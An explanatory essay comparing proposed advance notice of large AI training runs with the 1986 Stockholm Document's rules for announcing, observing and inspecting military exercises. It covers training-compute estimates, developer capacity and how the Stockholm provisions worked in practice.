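# Advance notice of large AI training runs on the model of the 1986 Stockholm Document

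## Military exercises and AI training runs: what is being compared

Advance notice of military exercises is an arms control measure. A state that plans to move many soldiers tells its neighbours beforehand, so that they do not mistake the exercise for the start of an invasion. The best-known rules of this kind are in the 1986 *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, or Stockholm Document. The thirty-five states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included members of both Cold War alliances and neutral countries, agreed to announce large exercises weeks ahead, exchange yearly calendars of them, and admit foreign observers and inspectors.

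Large AI training runs might call for similar advance notice. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model, and governments have begun to worry about what their rivals' models can do. A rule modelled on the Stockholm Document would require that a government be told of a very large run in another country before it started. The rule would cover runs above a set amount of computing power, just as the Stockholm Document covered exercises above a set number of troops or tanks. No treaty in force requires such notice. Some laws, company promises and draft treaties contain parts of such a rule, but nobody seems to have drafted a complete one.

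Specialists class advance notice as a confidence-building measure, an agreed act of openness that lets rivals check that an activity is not a threat, without limiting anyone's forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about applying such measures to AI, held by the AI developer OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The paper cites, among other historical precedents, the practice of inviting observers to exercises that an outside nation might otherwise find threatening. Its list of measures for AI includes crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and joint testing of models, but not advance notice of training runs.

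### Why an exercise alarms the neighbours

An army that rehearses a war does many of the things it would do at the start of one. *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) describes REFORGER, a regular exercise in which the United States moved one or two divisions, about 17,000 to 35,000 soldiers, to West Germany. The soldiers drew weapons from depots, loaded fuel and ammunition, and travelled to the areas where they would fight. The purpose was to practise reinforcing an ally, but the Warsaw Pact saw American divisions arriving, arming and moving into position, and could not confirm that purpose from the movement alone.

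The suspicion had grounds, since Warsaw Pact exercises served as cover for massing forces in and around Czechoslovakia before the Soviet invasion in 1968, as Blackwill and Legro recount. A logistics exercise called NEMAN mobilised reservists and civilian resources and moved Soviet troops and supplies across Poland. In 1980 and 1981 the Soviet Union and its allies held exercises around Poland during its political crisis, but no invasion followed. An outsider would probably have struggled to tell the two cases apart in the first days. Length gave some clue, because most exercises on both sides lasted four to twelve days, and the rare Warsaw Pact exercises that ran longer coincided with political turmoil or Soviet intervention in Eastern Europe.

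Advance notice lets neighbouring states compare what they see with what was announced. If a state announces 20,000 troops in a certain district for ten days in September, and 20,000 turn up and leave on time, the exercise was routine, but if 40,000 turn up or the troops stay longer, other governments have reason to ask questions. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, writes in a magazine of the OSCE (the CSCE's successor) that Europe's first such rules, in 1975, responded to a fear that large exercises could be used to launch surprise attacks. The arms control scholar Adam Daniel Rotfeld sees the main theme of the Stockholm Document as the wish of all its states to feel more certain that such an attack was impossible. Notice makes an unannounced concentration of troops stand out, but it cannot prove good faith, since a state could announce an exercise and then use it to attack.

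### What a training run is

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and what it can do depends on the strengths of the connections between them. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights. The network processes an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. In pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A fast network links the chips into a cluster so that they can work on the same run.

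Post-training then refines the base model. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of data, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers use automatic scores or human judgements to reward good attempts and penalise bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Post-training has usually needed less computation than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that since early 2025 a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

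If "training run" meant pre-training alone, a developer could take an existing base model, improve it greatly with reinforcement learning, and have nothing to announce. The term therefore has to cover any continuous computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. It leaves out the many small experiments that come before a big run, which also use substantial computing. The research institute Epoch AI studied the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took only a minority of what each spent on computing for research and development. Its earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was similar. An army's announced manoeuvres are likewise only part of its training, but a state that learned of every large run would still know little about the research behind it.

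### Measuring a run

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on a computer. The same letters often appear in figures for the speed of a chip, which is a different quantity. A chip has a speed in FLOP per second; a run has a size in total FLOP. The total that goes into making a model is its training compute, and for a single run the hardware gives it directly:

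**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The third factor, utilisation, is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, puts utilisation at around 30 to 50% for large runs.

A training run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip), could reach 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it would achieve 4 × 10^19. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide applies the same formula to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 40,000 times less. The largest run of known size on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some newer models,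 whose makers have published no figure, probably used more compute.

In the formula, half as many chips running for twice as long give the same total, so neither the size of a cluster nor the length of a run determines the total alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of that capacity were used for one run at 40% utilisation, the 90-day example would take six days, about as long as an ordinary Cold War exercise. In practice, developers have tended to use more chips to make runs larger rather than shorter, and frontier training runs, those among the largest of their time, have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense.

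A developer knows or can measure all four factors, but outsiders often have to guess them. When Epoch AI has only credible ranges for the hardware and the duration, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, it treats its estimate as uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction. A rival government may do better with spies and satellites, but an honest declaration would still give it information that is hard to get from outside.

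### The developers and their rivals

Few organisations can carry out a frontier training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading ones, all American or American-owned, and estimates the computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025, counted in H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
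| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

These figures include capacity used to serve users, so only part of the total was available for training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Unlike with an army, the planner of a run, the owner of the machines and the government that would have to inform other governments can therefore be three different bodies.

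Chinese developers use smaller data centres, judging by the sites that outsiders can identify. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an operating data centre in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips. This centre would need about 111 days for the run that Colossus 2 could in principle finish in six.

A government may fear a rival's training run for two reasons. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a rival's bid for a vastly more powerful AI threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and holds the advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the same two motives for sabotaging a rival's AI projects, or threatening to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, but gives reasons to doubt that they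 would do so over AI: cyberattacks might not work, and strikes on data centres would bring two nuclear powers, the United States and China, into conflict. It considers such a war more likely if one side could plainly see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very fast. More openness may therefore not always calm a rival.

The argument so far concerns a possible future, but there is some evidence that at least one government is already worried. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and the complaint concerned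 finished models, not the training runs that made them. A large run matters to a worried government mainly as an early sign that such a model is coming.

The announced size of a training run is only a vague sign of what the system will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release. An announcement of 3 × 10^26 FLOP gives the scale of the effort, but a foreign ministry cannot tell from it whether the system will write better software or break into power grids, and the developer may not know either. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the danger lies largely in the long ambiguous period before AI reaches general human-level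 ability, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. She argues that faster development could improve stability by ending the ambiguity sooner, although the danger she describes might also seem to be a reason for advance notice.

### Notice, approval and limit

There are three kinds of rules about training runs, and people often confuse them in public debate. Suppose a developer plans the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run from the example above.

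- **Notice:** the developer or its government tells others about the run, and the run starts on the planned day whatever they think of it.
- **Approval:** the developer asks first, and may not start until some authority agrees.
- **Limit:** the rule sets a ceiling, say 10^26 FLOP, and the developer may not exceed it, however early it tells anyone.

The Stockholm Document belongs almost entirely to the first kind. Its constraining provisions prohibited some very large exercises, but only those that a state had not announced far enough in advance. No other state could veto an exercise that met the deadline, so these provisions strengthened the duty to give notice without requiring approval. Richter treats ceilings on weapons as a separate branch of arms control, which European states negotiated alongside the rules on notice.

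Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before a frontier training run, and expects that this duty could in time become a required risk assessment and then prior approval, as for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. That prospect makes notice attractive to people who ultimately want an approval requirement, but it could also lead developers or states that fear one to resist notice.

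Advance notice is the least demanding kind of agreement. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that reveal much about their capabilities, and even less willing to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Beijing's position in 2026 fits this. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slower pace even as it warned that AI threatened China's stability. A duty to announce training runs would require some openness from China but no slowdown, though even that openness may be hard to get.

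### What remains when the run is over

The comparison is weakest in what remains after the activity ends. When an exercise finishes, the troops go home better trained, but the concentration of force that worried neighbouring states is gone, and assembling it again would take transport, fuel and weeks of preparation. After a training run, the model that worried other states remains.

A model is also easy to copy. Its weights are a computer file, and whoever holds them can run the model on other machines without repeating the training. A thief can take them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. A developer can also publish the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall them after that.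 The finished model can be trained further, and other developers can use its answers to train smaller models at far lower cost.

A missed announcement therefore has different consequences in the two cases. If a state hides an exercise and the troops return to barracks, its neighbours trust it less and may have been alarmed. A hidden training run, however, produces a model that still exists when the secret comes out, and there may already be copies in several countries. Late notice would still be useful because outsiders could test the model, but they would have lost the chance to object before it existed.

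## The Stockholm Document of 1986, provision by provision

### The Helsinki rule of 1975

The thirty-five CSCE states first agreed to announce military exercises in the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), eleven years before Stockholm. Its military section, the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, contained one fairly firm commitment. Each state would notify all the others at least 21 days before a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, or as early as it could if it arranged the manoeuvre at shorter notice.

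The states agreed that this commitment was voluntary. They could choose whether to invite observers, and nobody had a right to inspect anything. For the Soviet Union, the commitment covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

At first both alliances kept to the letter of the rule. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), an internal paper later declassified, counted thirteen NATO and nine Warsaw Pact exercises above the threshold and found that the states concerned had announced all of them. The Warsaw Pact notices came no earlier than the rule required and gave little detail. Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours to look around, and their hosts showed them staged demonstrations instead of the real exercise.

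The 250-kilometre limit caused trouble in September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, when the Soviet Union held an exercise of about 100,000 troops called ZAPAD-81. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation in Stockholm, told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US body that monitors the Helsinki agreements, that Moscow gave no notice and, when the United States protested, replied that the exercise lay outside the 250-kilometre strip (*Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986).

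### The talks, 1984 to 1986

The Stockholm conference opened on 17 January 1984, two months after the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. Other arms talks had stopped soon after the walkout. Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history based on British, French and American archives, notes that Stockholm was the only East–West arms negotiation still running. The conference's mandate called for measures that were militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and that covered all of Europe as far east as the Urals.

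NATO put forward six measures a week after the opening. It wanted states to exchange information on how their forces were organised and where they were based, to forecast their exercises every year, and to give 45 days' notice of exercises far below the Helsinki threshold. It also wanted observers at every announced activity, on-site inspection, and better means of communication between governments.

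The Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations of principle. They proposed a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty renouncing force, a freeze on military budgets, a European ban on chemical weapons, and nuclear-free zones. Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, dates the Soviet proposal for the treaty on force to 8 May 1984. Barry told the Commission that Western and neutral delegations regarded such proposals as unverifiable propaganda. A government preparing to attack can easily sign a promise of peace, but its neighbours can at least check whether it is following a rule about troop numbers.

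Western governments offered to discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss concrete measures. The two sides eventually agreed, and in December 1984 the conference set up working groups on that basis. The final document therefore opens with nineteen paragraphs on refraining from force and related principles, and the military rules start at paragraph 29. In 1985 the East gave its first figures for a notice rule, proposing 30 days' notice for exercises of 20,000 troops or more.

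On-site inspection was the hardest issue. Soviet negotiators argued that it belonged in disarmament treaties, not in an agreement on confidence-building. Lars-Erik Lundin, in a paper for the Toda Peace Institute, writes that the military establishments of several countries also resisted it. The Soviet position changed at a Politburo meeting on 26 June 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had invited the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, and sided with him against the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who opposed inspection. Two months later Akhromeyev travelled to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection. The Los Angeles Times article *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough and noted that no Soviet chief of staff had visited a Western country before.

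Britain and West Germany had meanwhile drafted a compromise that dropped NATO's demand for information on forces in their home bases and raised NATO's proposed notification threshold. Negotiators spent most of the last three weeks on numbers. The table compares the final text with the figures each side had proposed, as Kosaka, the State Department and the Los Angeles Times report them.

| Issue | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Final text |
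|---|---|---|---|
| Days of notice | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Troops that require notice | 20,000 | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| Troops that require observers | 18,000 | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Aircraft for inspections | The inspected state's | The inspecting state's, later a neutral state's | By mutual agreement |

NATO got nearly all it wanted on the length of notice, but the final threshold for observers was close to the Soviet figure. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the document on 22 September. It took effect on 1 January 1987.

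### Notice

Under paragraph 29 of the CSCE text, a state had to notify all the others in writing at least 42 days before a notifiable activity began. An exercise was notifiable if at any point it involved at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or 300 battle tanks, provided that these forces formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. A division has very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers; brigades and regiments are smaller. The tank threshold covered armoured forces that had few soldiers relative to their striking power.

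Barry thought the condition about structure made the rule easier to verify, presumably because an outsider can more easily recognise a division by its equipment and headquarters than count its soldiers. The condition also meant that 13,000 soldiers in scattered small units required no notice.

The threshold for amphibious landings and parachute assaults was only 3,000 troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* attributes the special rule on landings to Norway, which faced large Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula, just across its Arctic border.

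The thresholds of 13,000 troops and 300 tanks also applied to forces that arrived in Europe from elsewhere or gathered at one place within it. The Helsinki commitment had covered only manoeuvres, but under the Stockholm rule a government that massed two divisions near a border had to announce it even if it planned no exercise there. American divisions that flew in for REFORGER came under the rule on arrival.

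The document did not cover air or naval exercises held on their own. A state giving notice of a land exercise had to mention air forces if it expected them to fly 200 or more sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and to mention any naval gunfire in support of troops ashore. The Soviet Union had wanted to include independent naval exercises, which would have disadvantaged NATO more, but Gorbachev dropped the demand in January 1986.

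The state where the activity took place had to give notice, even if none of its own soldiers took part (paragraph 30). If American troops exercised in West Germany, West Germany had to give notice, and so did the United States if its own contingent reached the threshold. Exercises in North America required no notice, because the rules applied only in Europe.

Paragraphs 33 to 37 set out what a notice had to contain:

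- the name and general purpose of the activity, the states involved, the level of command, and the start and end dates;
- the number of troops from each state, and the number and type of divisions;
- the number of tanks, anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, heavy guns and rocket launchers, and helicopters;
- the planned number of aircraft sorties and their purpose;
- the area, with map co-ordinates where appropriate, and the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, from the first transfers to the recovery of the troops;
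- any changes from what the state had put in its annual calendar.

The dates for each phase let a neighbour follow the exercise day by day. NATO wanted states to identify the divisions taking part, but the document required only their number and type. Barry complained that Western countries had been naming their divisions since 1975 and that the Soviet Union would not do the same.

The requirement to give 42 days' notice had one large exception. If commanders called an exercise without warning their own troops, the state could wait to notify the others until the activity began (paragraph 32). Armies hold such alerts to test how fast their units can respond, and six weeks' warning would largely defeat that purpose. Barry acknowledged that this was a loophole and said that the West had asked for it because NATO needed this kind of training to guard against surprise attack. An aggressor could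 also have used the exception as cover. Other states would still hear of a large alert on the day it started and could ask to inspect it.

### Observation

The host had to invite observers from every other state when an activity reached 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and parachute assaults. The copy of the CSCE text in the online archive CVCE misprints 17,000 as 7,000, which is below the threshold for notice. The State Department's copy and summary both give 17,000, as do press reports from the time. Western military experts expected about 80 notices a year from the Warsaw Pact, of which perhaps 10 to 15 would concern exercises large enough to require observers.

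Each state could send two observers, so a host might receive as many as 68. They could be soldiers or civilians, and they had diplomatic immunity. The host sent invitations with the notice, and the invited states had 21 days to reply. If a state missed that deadline, the host could assume it was sending no one. The observation programme had to run from the time the activity first reached the threshold until the activity fell below it for the last time, which ruled out the visits of a few hours that had frustrated observers in the 1970s.

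The host kept a good deal of control. Its officers guided the observers, who had to follow their instructions. Observers could bring their own binoculars only if the host examined and approved them. The host had to provide a map, a daily schedule and daily briefings, and to show the observers the main combat units. In early 1985 NATO had asked for more, including the opportunity to talk to commanders and soldiers of all ranks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Wants East, West at Exercises*. The final text provides for visits to some units, and conversations with their commanders and troops, "whenever possible".

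The host did not have to show observers any restricted location, installation or defence site (paragraph 52), or invite anyone to an alert exercise lasting 72 hours or less. Observers were there to confirm that the activity was unthreatening and matched the notice, and they had no general right to examine the host's army.

### Annual calendars and constraining provisions

By 15 November each year, every state had to send the others a calendar of the notifiable activities it planned for the following year (paragraphs 55 to 58). Each entry gave the type and purpose of the activity, the area, the expected number of troops, the number and type of divisions, the planned duration, and the 14-day period in which it would start. The state could give the exact date and any other changes in the 42-day notice. If a state later decided on an exercise not in its calendar, it had to tell the others as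 soon as possible.

States could hold exercises of up to 40,000 troops that were not in the calendar, though they were supposed to add as few as possible. The constraining provisions (paragraphs 59 to 62) applied to larger exercises. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in the calendar by the November deadline. It also had to send out preliminary information on every exercise of that size a year earlier, by 15 November of the second year before the exercise. If it missed that earlier deadline for an exercise of more than 75,000 troops, it could not hold the exercise.

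The neutral states had proposed stricter rules that would have capped the size of any exercise at five times the notification threshold and its length at 17 days. NATO refused. Barry explained to the Commission that the Warsaw Pact rarely held exercises that involved 50,000 troops or lasted 17 days, whereas NATO held larger ones because it had to practise its defence. The limits would therefore have restricted NATO but barely affected the Warsaw Pact. Both alliances could more easily accept a rule that allowed exercises of any size if the state announced them early enough.

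The one and two years of notice given in the State Department's summary are approximate. Both deadlines fall on 15 November, so the actual warning depends on the time of year. An exercise of 45,000 troops on 1 January could start only 47 days after it was entered in the calendar, while one on 31 December would start more than thirteen months after. For exercises above 75,000 troops, the minimum warning ranged from about thirteen and a half months to about twenty-five and a half.

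The constraining provisions mattered more against intimidation than against a planned war, since a government that had decided to attack was unlikely to call it off over a missed deadline. A state might try to intimidate a neighbour in political crisis by holding a huge exercise on the border. It could not have foreseen the crisis by the previous November, so the exercise would break the rules on the day it began. The alert exception makes this somewhat less clear, because the text leaves room for argument over whether the size limits applied to a very large exercise that the commanders had not announced to their own troops.

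### Inspection

Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect an area of the other's territory (paragraphs 65 to 96). The requesting state had to give reasons, but the other could not refuse or delay the visit by disputing them. The document also mentions national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others remotely, such as satellites. Only a few of the thirty-five countries had satellites, and Barry gave this as the main reason for insisting on inspection, which was open to all of them.

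The receiving state had to reply to an inspection request within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The team could have up to four members and could split into two groups. It had 48 hours from its arrival in the area to complete the inspection, and could work from the ground, from the air, or both. A member of the Commission asked Barry how far Soviet troops might get in 36 hours. He answered that preparations for a major military move had taken much longer than 36 hours in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland. He expected inspection to help deter such a move, but not to prevent it.

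Inspectors had more freedom than observers. They chose the area, and the host's officials went with them but could not set their route. They brought their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Afterwards the inspecting state had to send its report to all the other states, so neutral countries also learned the result.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. NATO had wanted to limit how many inspections each state could request. The Warsaw Pact preferred to limit how many each state had to accept, which favored it because it had seven members and NATO had sixteen. It got this in exchange for agreeing to a higher number. Under this rule, three Soviet allies could use up the Soviet Union's quota by inspecting it early in the year. An annex records an understanding, in rather obscure language, that states would not use their alliances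 to get around the purpose of the inspection system.

A dispute over aircraft nearly wrecked the talks. The Soviet Union feared espionage and insisted on supplying the planes itself, while the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported fears within NATO that a host might supply defective ones. Both sides accepted vague wording suggested by West Germany, that they would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". Other clauses gave the inspectors some protection by letting them decide the flight path, speed and altitude, depart from the plan to look at something, and have one of their team check the aircraft's position on its instruments.

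Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft or other places to which the host normally restricted access. To stop a host from closing off a whole training ground, paragraph 74 bars restrictions on areas where notifiable activities can take place, except for certain installations, which should be as small as possible. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and compulsory inspection. This seems right for divisions in open country, but an inspector had no right to look inside a barracks. President Reagan was more careful, describing the inspections as suitable for the Stockholm measures but very different from those the United States would need to verify cuts in forces (Reagan Library, 1986).

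### Politically binding

Paragraph 101 of the Stockholm Document, which is not a treaty, makes its measures "politically binding". Barry explained this as a solemn undertaking to comply, without any legal obligation. No court could hear a complaint, and no organisation administered the rules. NATO had firmly opposed a permanent security body for the thirty-five states. Governments sent notices, calendars and requests for inspection to one another through their embassies.

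Barry said other states could respond to a breach by inspecting or by suspending their own obligations. When the Commission asked what would stop the Soviet Union from breaking the rules as it had in 1981, he replied "Nothing", but added that doing so would be more politically damaging than before.

### An exercise in September 1989

Suppose a state plans a ten-day exercise of 45,000 troops on its own territory, starting on 11 September 1989. Its first duty under the Stockholm rules falls due almost twenty-two months earlier.

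| Date | What happens | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 November 1987 | The host sends the other 34 states preliminary information: purpose, timeframe, duration, area, size and states involved | 59 |
| By 15 November 1988 | The host lists the exercise in its annual calendar for 1989, with a start window of, say, 4 to 17 September | 55, 56, 61 |
| By 31 July 1989 | The host sends the full notice, 42 days ahead, and invites two observers from each state | 29, 33–39 |
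| By 21 August | The invited states reply with the names and ranks of their observers, if the host sent the invitations on 31 July | 43, 44 |
| 11 September | The exercise begins | |
| 12 September | The force passes 17,000 troops; the observers, already in position, start their programme | 47, 48 |
| 19 September | The force falls below 17,000 for the last time, and the programme may end | 47 |
| 20 September | The exercise ends | |

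Under the Helsinki rule, the other states need not have heard anything before 21 August 1989.

Suppose satellite pictures lead a neighbouring state to suspect that the force is much larger than 45,000. At noon on 14 September it demands an inspection. The host must agree by noon on the 15th and admit the team by midnight that night. If the inspectors reach the area at 6 a.m. on the 16th, they may stay until 6 a.m. on the 18th, while the exercise is still going on.

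The consequences depend on which deadline the host misses. If it does not forecast the exercise in November 1987, it has broken a commitment but may still hold the exercise, because the ban at that stage applies only above 75,000 troops. If it leaves the exercise out of the calendar of November 1988, it may not hold it at that size in 1989. It could cut the force to 40,000, tell the other states as soon as possible, and go ahead after 42 days' notice. To move the start to 25 September, outside the window in the calendar, the host needs only to give the new date in its notice and send the notice by 14 August.

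## How the Stockholm rules worked in practice

### The first four years

Most states kept to the Stockholm rules from the start. By 6 January 1987, five days after the rules took effect, the Warsaw Pact had invited Western observers to nine manoeuvres for that year, more than in the previous ten years together, according to NATO sources cited in the Los Angeles Times. All thirty-five states exchanged their yearly calendars. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, counts the notifiable exercises that they went on to hold:

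| Exercises held by | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | 25 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
| NATO | 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Neutral and non-aligned states | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All states | 48 | 39 | 27 | 10 |

Observers attended 35 exercises in the first two years, according to SIPRI (1989), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A British defence minister, in Hansard (1988), counted 17 exercises large enough to require observers in 1987, eight by the Warsaw Pact and nine by NATO, which leaves 18 for 1988. States planned another 16 for 1989. Inspections rose from five in 1987 to thirteen in 1988 and continued until at least September 1990, when a Soviet team came to Britain, according to Hansard (1990).

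The calendars for 1987 proved accurate. States had listed 47 exercises: 25 by the Warsaw Pact, 17 by NATO and five by neutral countries. The Warsaw Pact held 25. NATO held its 17 and added four alerts, and Switzerland cut its three exercises to below 13,000 troops, so they no longer required notice. These changes account for the total of 48 in the table.

The Warsaw Pact sent less than a third of the 80 or so notices a year that Western experts had expected. But the British government had found no evidence of non-compliance by April 1988, and in October 1989 it told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied. The experts may have guessed too high, or the Warsaw Pact may have done more of its training in groups of fewer than 13,000 troops, which the rules allowed.

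SIPRI found only two late notices in the first two years, both from neutral countries. Austria gave notice on 13 February 1987 of an exercise that began on 16 February. Its deadline had been 5 January, four days after the rules took effect. Yugoslavia was late with a notice that October. No other state complained in public about either case.

### What the inspectors saw

American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, in the Byelorussian Military District near Minsk. In September a British team inspected Soviet and East German troops around Wittenberg and Cottbus. The US government reported that both hosts had fully met their responsibilities, although there were questions about which areas counted as restricted, and the British inspectors had trouble communicating with one another.

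Inspections were small. For one near Odessa in April 1988, Britain sent two lieutenant colonels, a squadron leader and an army captain, who arrived at midnight and left 46 hours later, according to Hansard (1989). Some hosts were open about inspections. East Germany's state news agency, ADN, reported a West German inspection on the day it ended and listed the places it had covered (*FRG Inspectors Complete Work*, 1988).

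Governments gave SIPRI eight of the eighteen inspection reports from 1987 and 1988. All eight were positive on the whole, and no inspecting state alleged that an exercise differed from its notice. But inspectors repeatedly complained that inspections started late, that NATO teams' radios were too weak, and that hosts closed some areas. They also often could not reach enough places or people to judge the activity's size clearly. This makes the lack of allegations weaker evidence that the notices were accurate, because four officers with 48 hours and limited access would probably notice an extra division but could easily miss a few thousand extra soldiers.

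Two of the eighteen inspections, one by each alliance, covered activities that nobody had announced. These were an important test of the system, because a state that wanted to hide an exercise would not announce it. Neither inspection led to an accusation.

The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the best satellites, made ten of the eighteen inspections in those two years, although Barry had defended inspection as a help to countries without satellites. Their allies made the other eight, and the neutral countries made none.

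Observers gradually got better treatment than the Stockholm Document promised. At a Soviet–Czechoslovak exercise in March 1988, they could use their own cameras and dictaphones for most of the programme, not just binoculars. In April 1988, Finland invited observers to an exercise of 13,000 troops, although it only had to do so at 17,000.

### Why exercises shrank

Exercises became fewer and smaller. The number that required notice fell by almost four fifths between 1987 and 1990, and from 1991 to 2003 it never exceeded eight a year. In September 1988 an American exercise in West Germany called Certain Challenge involved 128,500 troops. Three years later NATO's largest exercise, Certain Shield, involved 28,400 instead of the planned 42,850. The Soviet Union forecast only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in these years, and held it in 1988 with 21,000.

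Politics and money explain most of this. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would halve the number of Soviet tanks in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Warsaw Pact's military structures ceased to exist in March 1991, and its former members could no longer afford big manoeuvres. The Soviet Union had planned four large exercises for 1991, but it reduced three to below the threshold and cancelled the fourth. For Europe as a whole, Lachowski points to a weaker sense of threat, smaller armies and budgets, new military doctrines, the use of computer simulations in place of troops, and more concern for the environment and for people living near training areas. He does not list the notice rules as a cause.

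The rules may still have had some effect. The number of NATO exercises that required notice halved between 1987 and 1989, largely before the Berlin Wall fell. But relations with Moscow were already improving by then, and a duty to announce exercises gives a state little reason to hold fewer of them, apart from the trouble of hosting up to 68 observers. Switzerland scaled back three exercises in 1987, but probably not to avoid the rules, since it was neutral and had little to hide after announcing the exercises in its calendar.

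### The Vienna Documents

The CSCE states replaced the Stockholm rules with the Vienna Document in November 1990 and revised it in 1992, 1994 and 1999. The table leaves out the lower thresholds for landings and parachute assaults.

| Document | Notice required from | Observers required from | Rule for the largest exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | Banned if announced too late |
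| Vienna 1990 | Same | Same | Two-year forecast required from 40,000 troops |
| Vienna 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Also limited to one above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks per state every two years |
| Vienna 1994 | Same, or 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 heavy guns | Same, or 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 heavy guns | Same |
| Vienna 1999 | Same | Same | One every three years, with limits on armoured vehicles and guns as well |

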